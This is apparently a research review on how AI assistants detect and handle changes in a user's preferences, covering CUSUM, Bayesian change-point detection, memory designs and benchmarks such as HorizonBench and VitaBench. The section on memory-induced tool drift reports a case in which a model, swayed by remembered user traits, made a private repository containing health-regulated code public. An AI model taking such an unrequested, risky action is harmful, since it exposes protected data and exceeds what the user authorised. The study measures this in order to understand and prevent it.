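In a short scripted conversation that illustrates the signal, the user asks for something funny, then says "Actually, I have a serious task now" and wants more detail. The system reacts at once, and both GPT-4 and human judges rated its next answer much higher than one produced without the method. But the user states the change explicitly, and it looks more like a shift in context than a change of preference, since the user may well want jokes again after finishing the task.

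Gradual forgetting also depends on new evidence continuing to arrive. *PREFER* (2026) simulates readers whose interest moves from one aspect of product reviews to another, and finds that its estimates lag behind the change. A version that chose which parts of the reviews to show partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, probably because it kept showing material its current estimate ranked low. *PEARL* (2026) reports something similar for simulated users, 75% of whom reverse their preferences over three rounds and then settle. A method that tried more options during the change was 3.6 points ahead of a purely greedy one by the tenth round. The assistant in the flat could likewise offer sharing now and then, even when it expects a refusal.

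Updating a shared model for some people can also make it forget what it learned about others. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies shopping recommendations from a language model that many customers share. Retraining the model only on new purchases keeps up with active customers but erases what it had learned about inactive ones, whose tastes may not have changed. The paper's method filters out purchases that no longer reflect a customer's tastes and updates only the layers of the model that respond most to the change. A company that runs one assistant for thousands of homes would face the same problem if it stored what it learned about residents in the shared model.

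### CUSUM

Gradual forgetting treats every evening as slightly out of date, even in years when nothing changes. *Change-point detection* instead keeps the old estimate at full strength until there is enough evidence against it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the idea to quality control in factories. Walter Shewhart's charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits, so they could miss small faults for a long time. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now called *CUSUM*, for "cumulative sum".

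CUSUM compares two descriptions of the data, one for before the change and one for after. Each observation *x* receives a score equal to the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. The running total is

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + score of *x*ₙ),

and the alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

In the flat, a shared evening is four times as probable at the new rate as at the old one (0.8 against 0.2), and an evening without sharing is a quarter as probable. The two scores are therefore equal and opposite, so the assistant can add 1 for each shared evening and subtract 1 for each of the others, never letting the total fall below zero. If she shares on Monday and Tuesday, doesn't on Wednesday, and shares again on Thursday and Friday, the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. An assistant with its alarm set at 3 reacts on Friday, while one with its alarm set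 at 4 keeps waiting.

The counter's lower limit of zero matters because, without it, 90 evenings at the old rate would take the counter down to about −54. At the new rate it gains 0.6 per evening on average, so it would then need about 95 evenings to reach 3.

The threshold determines both the false alarms and the detection delay. These averages start from a counter at zero and assume that evenings are independent of each other:

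| Alarm at | Evenings until a false alarm | Delay if her rate rises to 80% | Delay if her rate rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 | 73.9 |

Raising the alarm threshold from 3 to 4 makes false alarms about four times rarer and delays detection of a rise to 80% by less than two evenings. The best threshold depends on how often her priorities really change. If they change once every two years, an alarm set at 3 will go off falsely about five times for each real change, and one set at 4 about once or twice.

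No other rule does better than CUSUM on this trade-off when rules are judged by their worst-case delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule has the shortest expected delay for every possible date of the change. Lorden therefore compared the worst-case delays of rules with the same average time to a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that he proved CUSUM nearly optimal by this standard when false alarms are rare, and that George Moustakides later proved it exactly optimal. The proofs assume independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change. A person's choices may not be independent, since a woman who shares tonight because she feels ill will probably feel ill tomorrow too.

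The last column of the table shows what happens when the assumed change is wrong. The counter is set to detect a rise to 80%, so if her rate rises only to 40%, it still loses more points than it gains. It reaches the threshold only if a run of shared evenings occurs by chance, and each step up in the threshold nearly doubles the delay.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, prove a general version of this for the memories of language-model agents. Many such agents store a solution they have worked out, add a point when it succeeds, subtract one when it fails and discard it when its score gets too low. Zhou and colleagues show that keeping a capped score like this is exactly CUSUM for one particular change in the failure rate, although nobody chose that change. With equal points for success and failure, the change is a reversal, such as from failing 5% of the time to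 failing 95% of the time. A rise from 5% to 25% is very hard to detect with this scoring. They calculate that, to detect that rise, each failure should subtract about seven times as many points as a success adds, which makes detection about 6 to 13 times faster, depending on how rare false alarms have to be.

Some widely used counters don't limit how much credit a solution can build up, and the agent discards the solution only after it loses that credit. If the solution's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, one of these counters has at least a 50% chance of never discarding it, and another has at least an 89% chance. In a test with questions about facts that the researchers kept changing, counters like these left about half of the outdated solutions in use at the end, compared with 2% for a properly weighted CUSUM.

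The same remedy helps in the flat. If the assistant adds 2 for each shared evening, subtracts 1 for each other evening and sets its alarm at 10, it raises a false alarm about every 658 evenings and detects a rise in shared evenings to 40% after about 32. Both figures are better than those for the equal-points counter with its alarm at 4. But even a well-tuned detector needs about a month to detect such a change. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that, in general, the delay is long when the data before and after a change look similar.

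Zhou and colleagues assume that something can verify whether a stored solution was right, but the assistant can verify only whether it predicted her choice correctly. So a choice she made by mistake, or one her daughter made for her, is counted like any other.

### Bayesian change-point detection

CUSUM requires the assistant to specify in advance what the new sharing rate would be. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that doesn't need this estimate. It tracks the probability of every possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. Today might be the 95th evening of one long run, the fifth of a new run, or the first.

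Each new observation leads to the same few steps:

- For each run length, the method predicts the observation using only the data from that run.
- It raises the probability of the run lengths that predicted well and lowers that of the others.
- It splits the probability of each run between two possibilities, that the run continues and that a change has just ended it. The share that goes to a change is the *hazard rate*, which is 1 in 100 if changes come every 100 observations on average.
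- It rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and predicts the next observation by averaging over all the run lengths.

Suppose an agent has established a long-run sharing rate of 20%, the hazard rate is 1 in 100, and every sharing rate is initially equally likely after a change. In the week when she shared every evening except Wednesday, the probability that a change happened that week is about a third by Friday. The predicted chance that she shares the next evening is 36%, a compromise between the old rate and that week's. If the next five evenings go the same way, the probability of a change during the ten evenings rises to about 96%.

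This probability is more informative than an alarm. If it is a third, the assistant might avoid decisions that depend heavily on the old estimate without discarding it. The method's predictions also become less certain just after a change, when it has only a few observations. Adams and MacKay point this out in measurements taken while drilling a well, where changes in the rock appear as jumps in the signal. They also applied the method to daily Dow Jones returns from 1972 to 1975 and to more than a century of British mining disasters.

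The hazard rate is still a guess, and a person provides much less data than a stock market. If the woman's priorities change only once every few years, the assistant will never see enough changes to estimate how often they happen. It would have to use a rate estimated from other people, which may not fit her.

Adams and MacKay also assume that conditions before a change are no help in predicting conditions after it. That is reasonable for layers of rock, but it is wrong for a woman whose nurse comes back, because what she wanted before the nurse left can help predict what she wants now.

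### When no explanation fits

Both methods detect changes in data that the assistant already knows how to describe. An estimate can also stop fitting because the person has begun to care about something that isn't on the assistant's list of values. Updating the weights on privacy and safety is then the wrong response, because no weights on the listed values can account for the missing one.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot a way to detect that its estimate has stopped fitting. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and people either demonstrate how it should move or push it while it is moving. The robot models their behaviour using weights θ, which represent how much they care about a few features, such as the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop.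 It also assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which a number β describes how reliably people choose movements that score well under their weights, from random choice at β = 0 to almost perfect choice at a very high β.

Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it together with the weights. If some set of weights explains a movement well, the robot gives that set a high β. If none does, the person seems to act at random, and β is low for every set. The robot treats this as a sign that its list of features is incomplete.

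Twelve people showed the robot how to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was one of the robot's features, and ten of the demonstrations led to high confidence in the right explanation. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of its features, the robot had low confidence in every explanation. But from a different starting position, some of the movements away from the body also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a single demonstration often led to low confidence even though the robot had that feature, because people lowered the cup gradually and the robot's formula gave a higher score to moving it down at once.

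For pushes, the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the actual push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If someone pushes hard sideways and the cup ends up slightly nearer the table, a light downward push would have brought it just as near, so the person probably wasn't trying to move the cup towards the table. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that the features it knows explain the push.

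Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 participants who corrected the robot in four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high above the table in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. It had a feature for what needed correcting in only one task of each pair.

The new method did no worse than learning from every push when the robot had the feature, and ended up significantly closer to the intended movement when the robot lacked it (p = 0.001). Participants also noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding them. That makes sense, because the robot had avoided learning the wrong thing but still hadn't learned what they wanted.

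An assistant could use the same test on a month of evenings. Suppose the woman shares on 9 of 10 evenings with a nurse and on 1 of 20 without. An assistant that doesn't know about the nurse can fit only a single rate of one in three. This rate gives her actual choices a geometric average probability of 0.53, hardly better than a coin toss. Fitting separate rates for evenings with and without the nurse raises the average to 0.79. The poor fit of the single rate gives the assistant reason to look for something it has left out.

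But the fit would be just as poor if there had been no nurse and the woman had changed her mind after the twentieth evening. Bobu and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay the same, and leave people who change their minds to future work. They also acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. They consider its biggest limitation to be that when a model has many possible explanations, one of them will usually fit, and the remaining mismatch will then be treated as noise. A language model probably has this weakness to an extreme degree, because it can generate a plausible reason for what happened on almost any evening.

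Later research deals with what the robot should do next. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot asks the person for *feature traces*, short movements from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. For example, someone can teach the robot about the laptop by starting with the cup above it and moving the cup away. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the idea to teaching each feature in advance. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person move an object while the robot's path stays the same, so that only that object can explain the correction. These methods suit features with a position in space, and it is harder to imagine how someone would use them to teach an agent about a fear of ending up in a care home.

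### Rewards that change over time

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for one reward function that explains all of a person's behaviour. Letting the reward function vary over time makes an already ambiguous problem more ambiguous. If the reward function can change every evening, the agent can explain anything the woman does by assigning her new priorities each time.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the ambiguity now arises at every time step, and proposes further assumptions to limit it. One is that the reward function switches as few times as possible, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding such an explanation. If the woman keeps her record private for five evenings and then shares it for five, a single switch is enough to explain her behaviour. Another assumption is that the reward functions at different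 times are all built from the same small set of features.

Assuming the fewest possible switches is sensible for value changes, which are probably rare, but it works badly for context shifts. If she shares every Saturday because her grandchildren read the record with her daughter, a method that counts switches needs two a week, one on Saturday and one on Sunday, while a model that includes "Saturday" as a feature of the context needs none. The rule is therefore useful only once the agent has accounted for recurring contexts.

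*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) instead applies gradual forgetting to reward functions. Many learning algorithms make smaller corrections as evidence accumulates, as a plain average does. The paper's algorithm makes corrections of a constant size, so it can keep following a reward function that jumps at unknown times. It doesn't need a model of the jumps, and the paper uses one only to analyse how well the algorithm tracks them. The algorithm keeps its estimate up to date but doesn't identify when the reward function changed.

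### When an old situation returns

The nurse leaves and comes back three months later. An assistant that relies on gradual forgetting has to relearn the 80% rate when she returns, and the 20% rate when she leaves again. With β = 0.9, its estimate takes about seven evenings to rise past 50%. If the nurse stays for a week at a time, the estimate will be below 50% for almost all of each visit, although the true rate is 80%.

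Computer scientists call this *recurring concept drift*. *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (2018) notes that methods which ignore recurrence can lose a lot of accuracy, even if they cope well with gradual change. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) measured this loss on three standard artificial data sets, using a prediction model that works from a limited set of recent examples. Just after an old pattern returned, the model was right between 17% and 51% of the time if it kept only the newest examples, and at least 99% of the time if it received stored examples of the old pattern.

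Discarding all the examples as soon as a detector signals a change also restored accuracy in that test, because enough new examples arrived quickly. The assistant gets only one new example a day, so it has more to gain from keeping old ones. The stored examples also have to be assigned to the right periods. When the researchers shifted the boundaries so that stored periods mixed examples of different patterns, reusing old examples went from 3.09 points better than starting afresh to 3.67 points worse. An assistant that dates the nurse's arrival a few days late would store some of her evenings as ordinary ones, and would later reuse an estimate that mixes the two.

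*AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025) describes an early scheme that combines detection with memory. When a detector signals a change, the system tests its stored models on the new data. If one predicts well enough, the system reuses it. Otherwise, it trains and stores a new one. In the flat, the assistant would need to compare only a few known rates instead of every possible rate. Three shared evenings in a row are 64 times as probable at the nurse's rate of 80% as at the ordinary 20%.

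An assistant's memory needs to allow for estimates that stop applying only temporarily. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that revises stored preferences when a user's feedback shows that they have changed, for example when someone has a new favourite drink. That suits a lasting change, but overwriting the woman's ordinary rate during the nurse's visit would lose it. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each belief about a user with its evidence, scope and status. With such a record, an assistant could mark the ordinary rate as set aside while the nurse is there and restore it afterwards. It should then treat the rate as a starting point and keep checking it, since the woman may have changed her mind in the meantime.

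### What an alarm leaves open

All these methods respond to a mismatch between what the agent expected and what it observed. If the woman makes the same choices, the counter changes in the same way whether she has a nurse in the house, has changed her mind or has stopped reading the panel. An alarm therefore shows that something has probably changed, but not what. Lowering the threshold makes the alarm go off earlier but doesn't help the agent identify the cause. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) adds another possible cause for assistants that read documents, which is that someone other than the user may have written the evidence.

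The methods can, however, suggest when the change began, which helps the assistant narrow down the causes. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point at which a language model becomes confident in its reasoning. It notes that the running total equals the strongest evidence over all possible starting points. The most likely start is therefore just after the total was last at zero. The Bayesian method gives a probability for each date. If the evidence points to Monday, the assistant can look up what else happened that day and ask about it. It may find that the nurse and the new pill box both arrived that day.

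## How often do language-model assistants apply outdated preferences?

A change in preference is easier to detect from a regular series of observations, such as a log of evenings on which the woman did or didn't share her record. A language-model assistant usually has months of conversation instead, in which a user may state a preference once and never mention it again. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave language models such histories and asked which of five replies would suit the user now. On 200 questions where the preference had changed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked the reply that fitted the old preference 29.5% of the time and the one that fitted the new preference 28.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did much better, picking the old-preference reply 19.5% of the time and the new-preference reply 63.5% of the time.

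The users were simulated and the researchers kept only difficult questions, so these aren't everyday error rates. But an assistant can have all of someone's conversations available and still act on what she wanted months ago.

### Full histories, retrieved records and summaries

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so an assistant has to receive information about a user as text with each request. The simplest way is to supply the *full history*, every past conversation in order. This gets expensive, and a long enough history exceeds what the model can read at once. A system with *retrieved records* stores the history in pieces and looks up the few that most resemble each request. With a *rewritten summary*, a language model updates a short profile of the user after each batch of conversations, and the assistant reads only the profile.

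An outdated preference can remain in any of them. Suppose the woman in the flat says in March, "Don't tell my daughter when I've been up in the night." In June she mentions that she fainted on the way to the bathroom and lay there until morning. In July, the assistant drafts her weekly message to her daughter.

With the full history, the model has both remarks, but only the one from March is an instruction about her daughter, so it has to infer that the fainting may have changed her mind. A search for text that resembles "weekly message to my daughter" will probably return the March remark and miss the June one, which doesn't mention her daughter. With a summary, the result depends on how the model rewrote it in June. If the model noted the fainting under "health" and left the March rule unchanged, the rule stays in force, and the assistant can't check her original words.

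Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because a search finds it more easily. They reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving that information than on correcting or discarding it.

### What a test of preferences says about values

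Most tests concern preferences, such as a taste for light food or step-by-step advice, and a preference can change while the values behind it stay the same. Someone who gives up spicy food because of a stomach complaint may care about health and pleasure as much as before. An assistant that keeps ordering her chilli hotpot is using an outdated preference, but its estimate of her values may still be accurate. A person's priorities can also change a good deal before any of her choices do.

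An error rate for preferences therefore can't stand in for an error rate for value estimates. Values also seem to change more slowly than tastes, so estimates of them are less likely to go out of date.

The causes of these failures probably also apply to values. In both cases the assistant has to notice that an event has undermined something it stored earlier, and with values the connection is usually less direct. One simulated user in HorizonBench likes her questions to be answered with philosophical questions until she becomes a chief executive, and then she wants direct answers. A model that can't infer this change is unlikely to infer how a fall has affected someone's wish for privacy. This is an extrapolation, though, because none of these tests involves ranking a person's values.

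### Failing to use a preference that still holds

An assistant can also ignore a preference that never changed, and a good test has to distinguish this from a failure to update. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline with a test called PrefEval. It pairs 1,000 preferences with later questions and expresses each preference in three ways, some direct and some indirect. For example, a user says he doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, and wrote the questions so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference.

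The table gives the share of answers that respected a directly stated preference, for questions about restaurants while travelling. A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it. The reminder was a one-sentence instruction for the model to consider what the user had said about their preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
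| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

With the reminder, o1-preview could find the remark in a history of about 100,000 *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models process. Without the reminder, it mostly didn't use the remark, even though it could find it. The other two models seem to have had the same problem in short conversations but a different problem in long conversations, where the reminder didn't help.

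These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. HorizonBench tested newer models, but its questions are harder in other ways, so comparing the two sets of scores wouldn't show how much models have improved.

### When a life event changes the preference

In real conversations, nobody can be sure what a user wanted on a given date, so Li and colleagues simulate users instead. Their program first sets a user's preferences and the life events that change them. Language models then write six months of conversation to match. The user mentions each event without saying what she now prefers, although some later conversations reveal it.

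One simulated user owns a restaurant. In September, after a break-up, she finds stories and imagery comforting. By December, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. She is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, while the outdated one tells an inspiring story. The other three replies also suit the moment, but in styles she has no particular preference for.

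The full test has 4,245 questions about 360 users, with an average history of about 163,000 tokens. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five language models all answered it wrongly without the history, which removed more than 90% of the candidates. This usually removed questions whose most appealing reply was correct, which explains why ten of the 25 models they tested scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

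All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points (25.1% against 27.9%). Most of the errors would probably have occurred even if the preferences had not changed. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong replies.

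That second result depends heavily on which language model wrote the conversations. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of the errors on conversations written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash. The overall tendency to choose outdated replies therefore comes almost entirely from the o3 conversations. The lower accuracy on changed preferences is better supported, since it appears in all three sets of conversations. Li and colleagues add that accuracy was also lower for changing preferences than for fixed ones in an earlier test, PersonaMem-v2.

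The length of the history doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a separate set of shorter histories, users had expressed the preference at most 14 days before the question. In this set, the difference between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points, and 47.7% of the errors were outdated replies.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on the 200 questions that required GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to deal with a changed preference. They cut the history down to the relevant conversations, typically about 5,000 tokens. In another version, they added a sentence in which the user states her new preference. Finally, they had each model read the relevant conversations, write notes about the user and answer from the notes. They told the models to record any preference that had changed.

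| What the model answers from | GPT-6 Astra: current reply | GPT-6 Astra: outdated reply | Gemini 4 Argon: current reply | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

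Removing nearly all the irrelevant text helped neither model, so failing to find the evidence wasn't their only problem. Stating the change helped both, but GPT-6 Astra still chose the outdated reply about a quarter of the time. This looks more like the failure in PrefEval, where a model is given the preference but doesn't apply it. Some of Gemini's gain may be unrelated to the new preference, because its score on almost the same questions rose by 4.6 points when the extra sentence was about clearing out an email inbox.

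The models might also have failed because the events don't imply the new preferences. Li and colleagues checked this with three people, who read the old preference and what the user said about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases, but they may have guessed from the task that something had changed, whereas a model had to discover that. All three chose the intended preference in only 42 cases. On those clearer cases, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%.

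Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40.3% and 42.8% with ten retrieved messages, depending on the search method. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Someone's account of a diagnosis or a new job rarely resembles a later question about something else.

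### Summaries against retrieved records

In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forms of memory in assistants that order deliveries, visit shops and restaurants, or book travel for a user. They created 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The average user's preferences change 48 times, but only about 12 of these changes remove or replace a preference, while the other 36 add one. The assistant has to infer these preferences and changes from conversations and from records of searches and purchases. About a fifth of the recorded activity is misleading, such as orders placed for somebody else.

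The summary in this test can be about 4,000 tokens long, and the search returns up to eight passages. The table shows the average share of tasks completed over four attempts.

| Model | Full history | Rewritten summary | Retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.4% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
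| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |

Chen and colleagues tested 27 configurations, counting models with and without extended reasoning separately. The summary did better than retrieval in 23 of them. The six strongest configurations did best with the full history, while many weaker ones did better with the summary, perhaps because they couldn't use a long text well.

Summaries look worse on consistency. In 25 of the 27 configurations, the model completed a larger share of tasks on all four attempts with retrieval than with a summary. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 29.9% of tasks with retrieval and 25.9% with a summary. This may be because a model writes a slightly different summary each time, while the search returns the same passages for the same request, but Chen and colleagues don't test that explanation.

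None of these figures measures how often assistants apply outdated preferences, because assistants also fail tasks for other reasons. When the researchers gave the assistants a correct list of the user's current preferences, Claude models still completed only 51.2% of tasks and DeepSeek models 52.7%, so about half the tasks would fail even with better memory.

One worked case follows a simulated 26-year-old user in Jinzhou, China. In the simulation's March 2027, she switches from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes. She starts to like durian that summer and stops eating pork late in the year. The summary records these changes, but the search keeps returning old evidence. In June it returns her spicy hotpot orders from 2026, and in September, when she is craving something sweet, its best match is a spicy Sichuan order from 2023. In December, when she asks for scissors, it returns old orders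 for pork-trotter hotpot but not her decision to avoid pork. This does no harm that day because her request is not about food.

The September request is for a Cantonese dessert soup, delivered to her home. Two shops sell a durian version under the same name. One is rated 5.0 and charges 26 yuan, and the other is rated 4.0 and charges 24. She has a standing rule that delivery shops must be rated at least 4.3, but doesn't repeat it in her message. Given the summary or the full history, the assistant chooses the first shop. Given retrieved records, which mention the durian but not the rule, it orders from the second shop without checking the rating and fails the task.

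So the order failed because the search had missed a stable preference. The assistant also read the outdated orders, but they didn't decide this purchase. Over her 20 tasks, the assistant's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.18 higher with the summary than with retrieval. But she is only one user, and the researchers chose the tasks in the case because the forms of memory gave different results on them.

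The summaries here are better than the notes in HorizonBench, probably because VitaBench users reveal changes more openly. Another VitaBench user says that fruit teas have started to taste too sweet and asks for watermelon flavour from now on, which any competent summary will include. In HorizonBench, the model has to infer the new preference from an event. If it doesn't do this while reading the conversation, it won't include the new preference in its notes.

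### A valid preference outside its scope

The *scope* of a preference is the set of situations in which it is meant to hold. One VitaBench user wants strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and asks for a coffee to be delivered for a meeting without giving the time. Both preferences are current, but the assistant has to ask when the meeting is to avoid applying one outside its scope. Claude models averaged 27.4% on tasks that needed a question or further investigation, compared with 46.0% on ordinary tasks.

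An assistant can order the wrong coffee because the person's preference has changed, or because it applied a current preference in the wrong situation. If the preference has changed, the assistant should replace it. But if the person still likes strong coffee in the morning, and the assistant deletes that preference after wrongly ordering strong coffee in the afternoon, it will get the next morning's order wrong too.

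In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a user's remembered habits affect an assistant's choices in unrelated work. In one of their 105 scenarios, the assistant remembers that its user skims novels, and the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The tool can validate the data quickly or comprehensively, and the risk is that the assistant will choose the quick check because its user reads quickly.

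Each scenario in Dabas and colleagues' study combines a professional task with irrelevant memories of one personal trait, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. They counted how many of the important settings became worse than those the model chose with no memories. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of these settings got worse with neutral memories, compared with 38% to 83% with memories of the trait. All eight models showed the effect, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

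The researchers revised each of these scenarios over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from shared words, as when a memory about "economy" travel appears alongside a setting called "economy". When the researchers exchanged memories between scenarios to remove such overlaps, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

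Opportunities for such errors are fairly common. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings that a personal trait might influence. They then tried to cause the error in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, memories of a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a private code repository public, although the code was subject to US rules on health data.

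Three widely used memory systems didn't prevent the problem, and the way they store memories can make it worse. They often saved a habit as a general instruction and dropped the personal context it belonged to. The assistant then couldn't tell that the instruction came from the user's leisure reading.

Value estimates seem especially likely to be applied outside their original scope, because they are abstract by design. If a user says "Don't tell my daughter when I've been up in the night", the scope is fairly clear. If a summary turns the remark into "values privacy highly", the assistant may also withhold a fainting episode from the user's doctor. Dabas and colleagues report that neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for relevance fully solved the problem. Ding and colleagues attach a scope to each stored item, specifying the user, task, tool, time or group it applies to. An assistant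 could record this scope when it first stores a remark, while it still has the surrounding conversation.

### Outdated facts and outdated preferences

Agents also rely on outdated facts, and that problem has a much simpler solution. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads in a shop's settings file that delivery is free for orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. The agent's context still contains the old figure, so when asked about an order of 60, it says that delivery isn't free.

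They call an observation *stale* if it is still in the agent's context but reading the same source again would give a different result. Their program, Concord, links each observation to its source and watches the source for changes. When the source changes, Concord updates the observation, removes it or makes the agent read the source again.

The test used 40 questions in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. The table shows how many each model answered correctly.

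| Model | No help | Warning that the file had changed | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 40 |

The method is sound whenever there is a source to reread, though a perfect score on 40 constructed questions doesn't prove that it will always work. The woman's priorities have no such source, so the assistant can't compare its estimate with a current copy. Asking her is the nearest equivalent, though the question itself can change her answer.

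After the warning, these models still got between 9 and 17 of the 40 questions wrong, although they could have read the file again. This is a bad sign for an assistant that relies on alarms from a change detector. Such an alarm is a similar warning, but it doesn't come with a file that contains the new answer.

However, an assistant can check some of the facts around a preference, such as whether the nurse is still staying or the phone works again. If it stored the March instruction with the circumstances at the time, it could mark the instruction as doubtful, without discarding it, when those circumstances changed.

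### What simulated users leave out

Researchers can know the correct answer when users are simulated, but simulated preferences change more neatly than real ones. In HorizonBench, a preference switches to one definite new value after one event, whereas a real person may waver, want both things or not know yet. A multiple-choice test could be harder for an assistant than real life, where users can complain about a bad reply, or easier, because real users may never mention the event that changed their mind. In VitaBench, a language model plays the user and grades the result, so the scores don't measure whether a real person would have been satisfied.

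Li and colleagues surveyed real people to set how often their simulated users change. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys. Each time, they described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

The researchers found that two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points for 17.5% of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way. An assistant that assumed a large change after every such event would therefore usually be wrong. The events may have caused fewer of these changes than the 17.5% suggests, because people's ratings also fluctuate when nothing has happened, and the calculation doesn't subtract that fluctuation.

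Almost all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They rated experiences they had planned, which may affect people differently from unplanned events such as a fall or a bereavement. They didn't use an assistant in the study, so their ratings can't show how often one would have acted on an outdated preference.

The result also depends on what counts as a change. With a threshold of one point instead of three, 69.6% of the events counted as changes, and with four points only 6.6% did. A one-point shift in how much someone likes spicy food hardly affects what an assistant should order for dinner. But if she was close to indifferent about sharing her record, a one-point shift in how much she cares about privacy could reverse the decision.

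## How can an agent tell a lasting change from a temporary one or a false signal?

In March, the woman in the flat told her assistant not to tell her daughter when she had been up in the night. One evening in October, the assistant reads the sentence "My daughter can see everything now." It could mean at least four things:

- She has changed her mind.
- She means only while the nurse is staying.
- She is being sarcastic, because the assistant has just asked her about sharing for the third time that week.
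- Somebody else wrote the sentence. It comes from her son's email, which she asked the assistant to read out.

The March instruction is permanently outdated only if she has changed her mind. If she means only during the nurse's stay, the assistant should suspend the instruction and restore it afterwards. The instruction still applies if the signal was sarcasm or the son's email.

In a preprint from September 2026, Hossain and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has learned that its user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, it reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want short answers only in brief team meetings, may be mocking a long reply, or may not have written the sentence at all. The researchers built a system called CAPTURE to tell these four cases apart.

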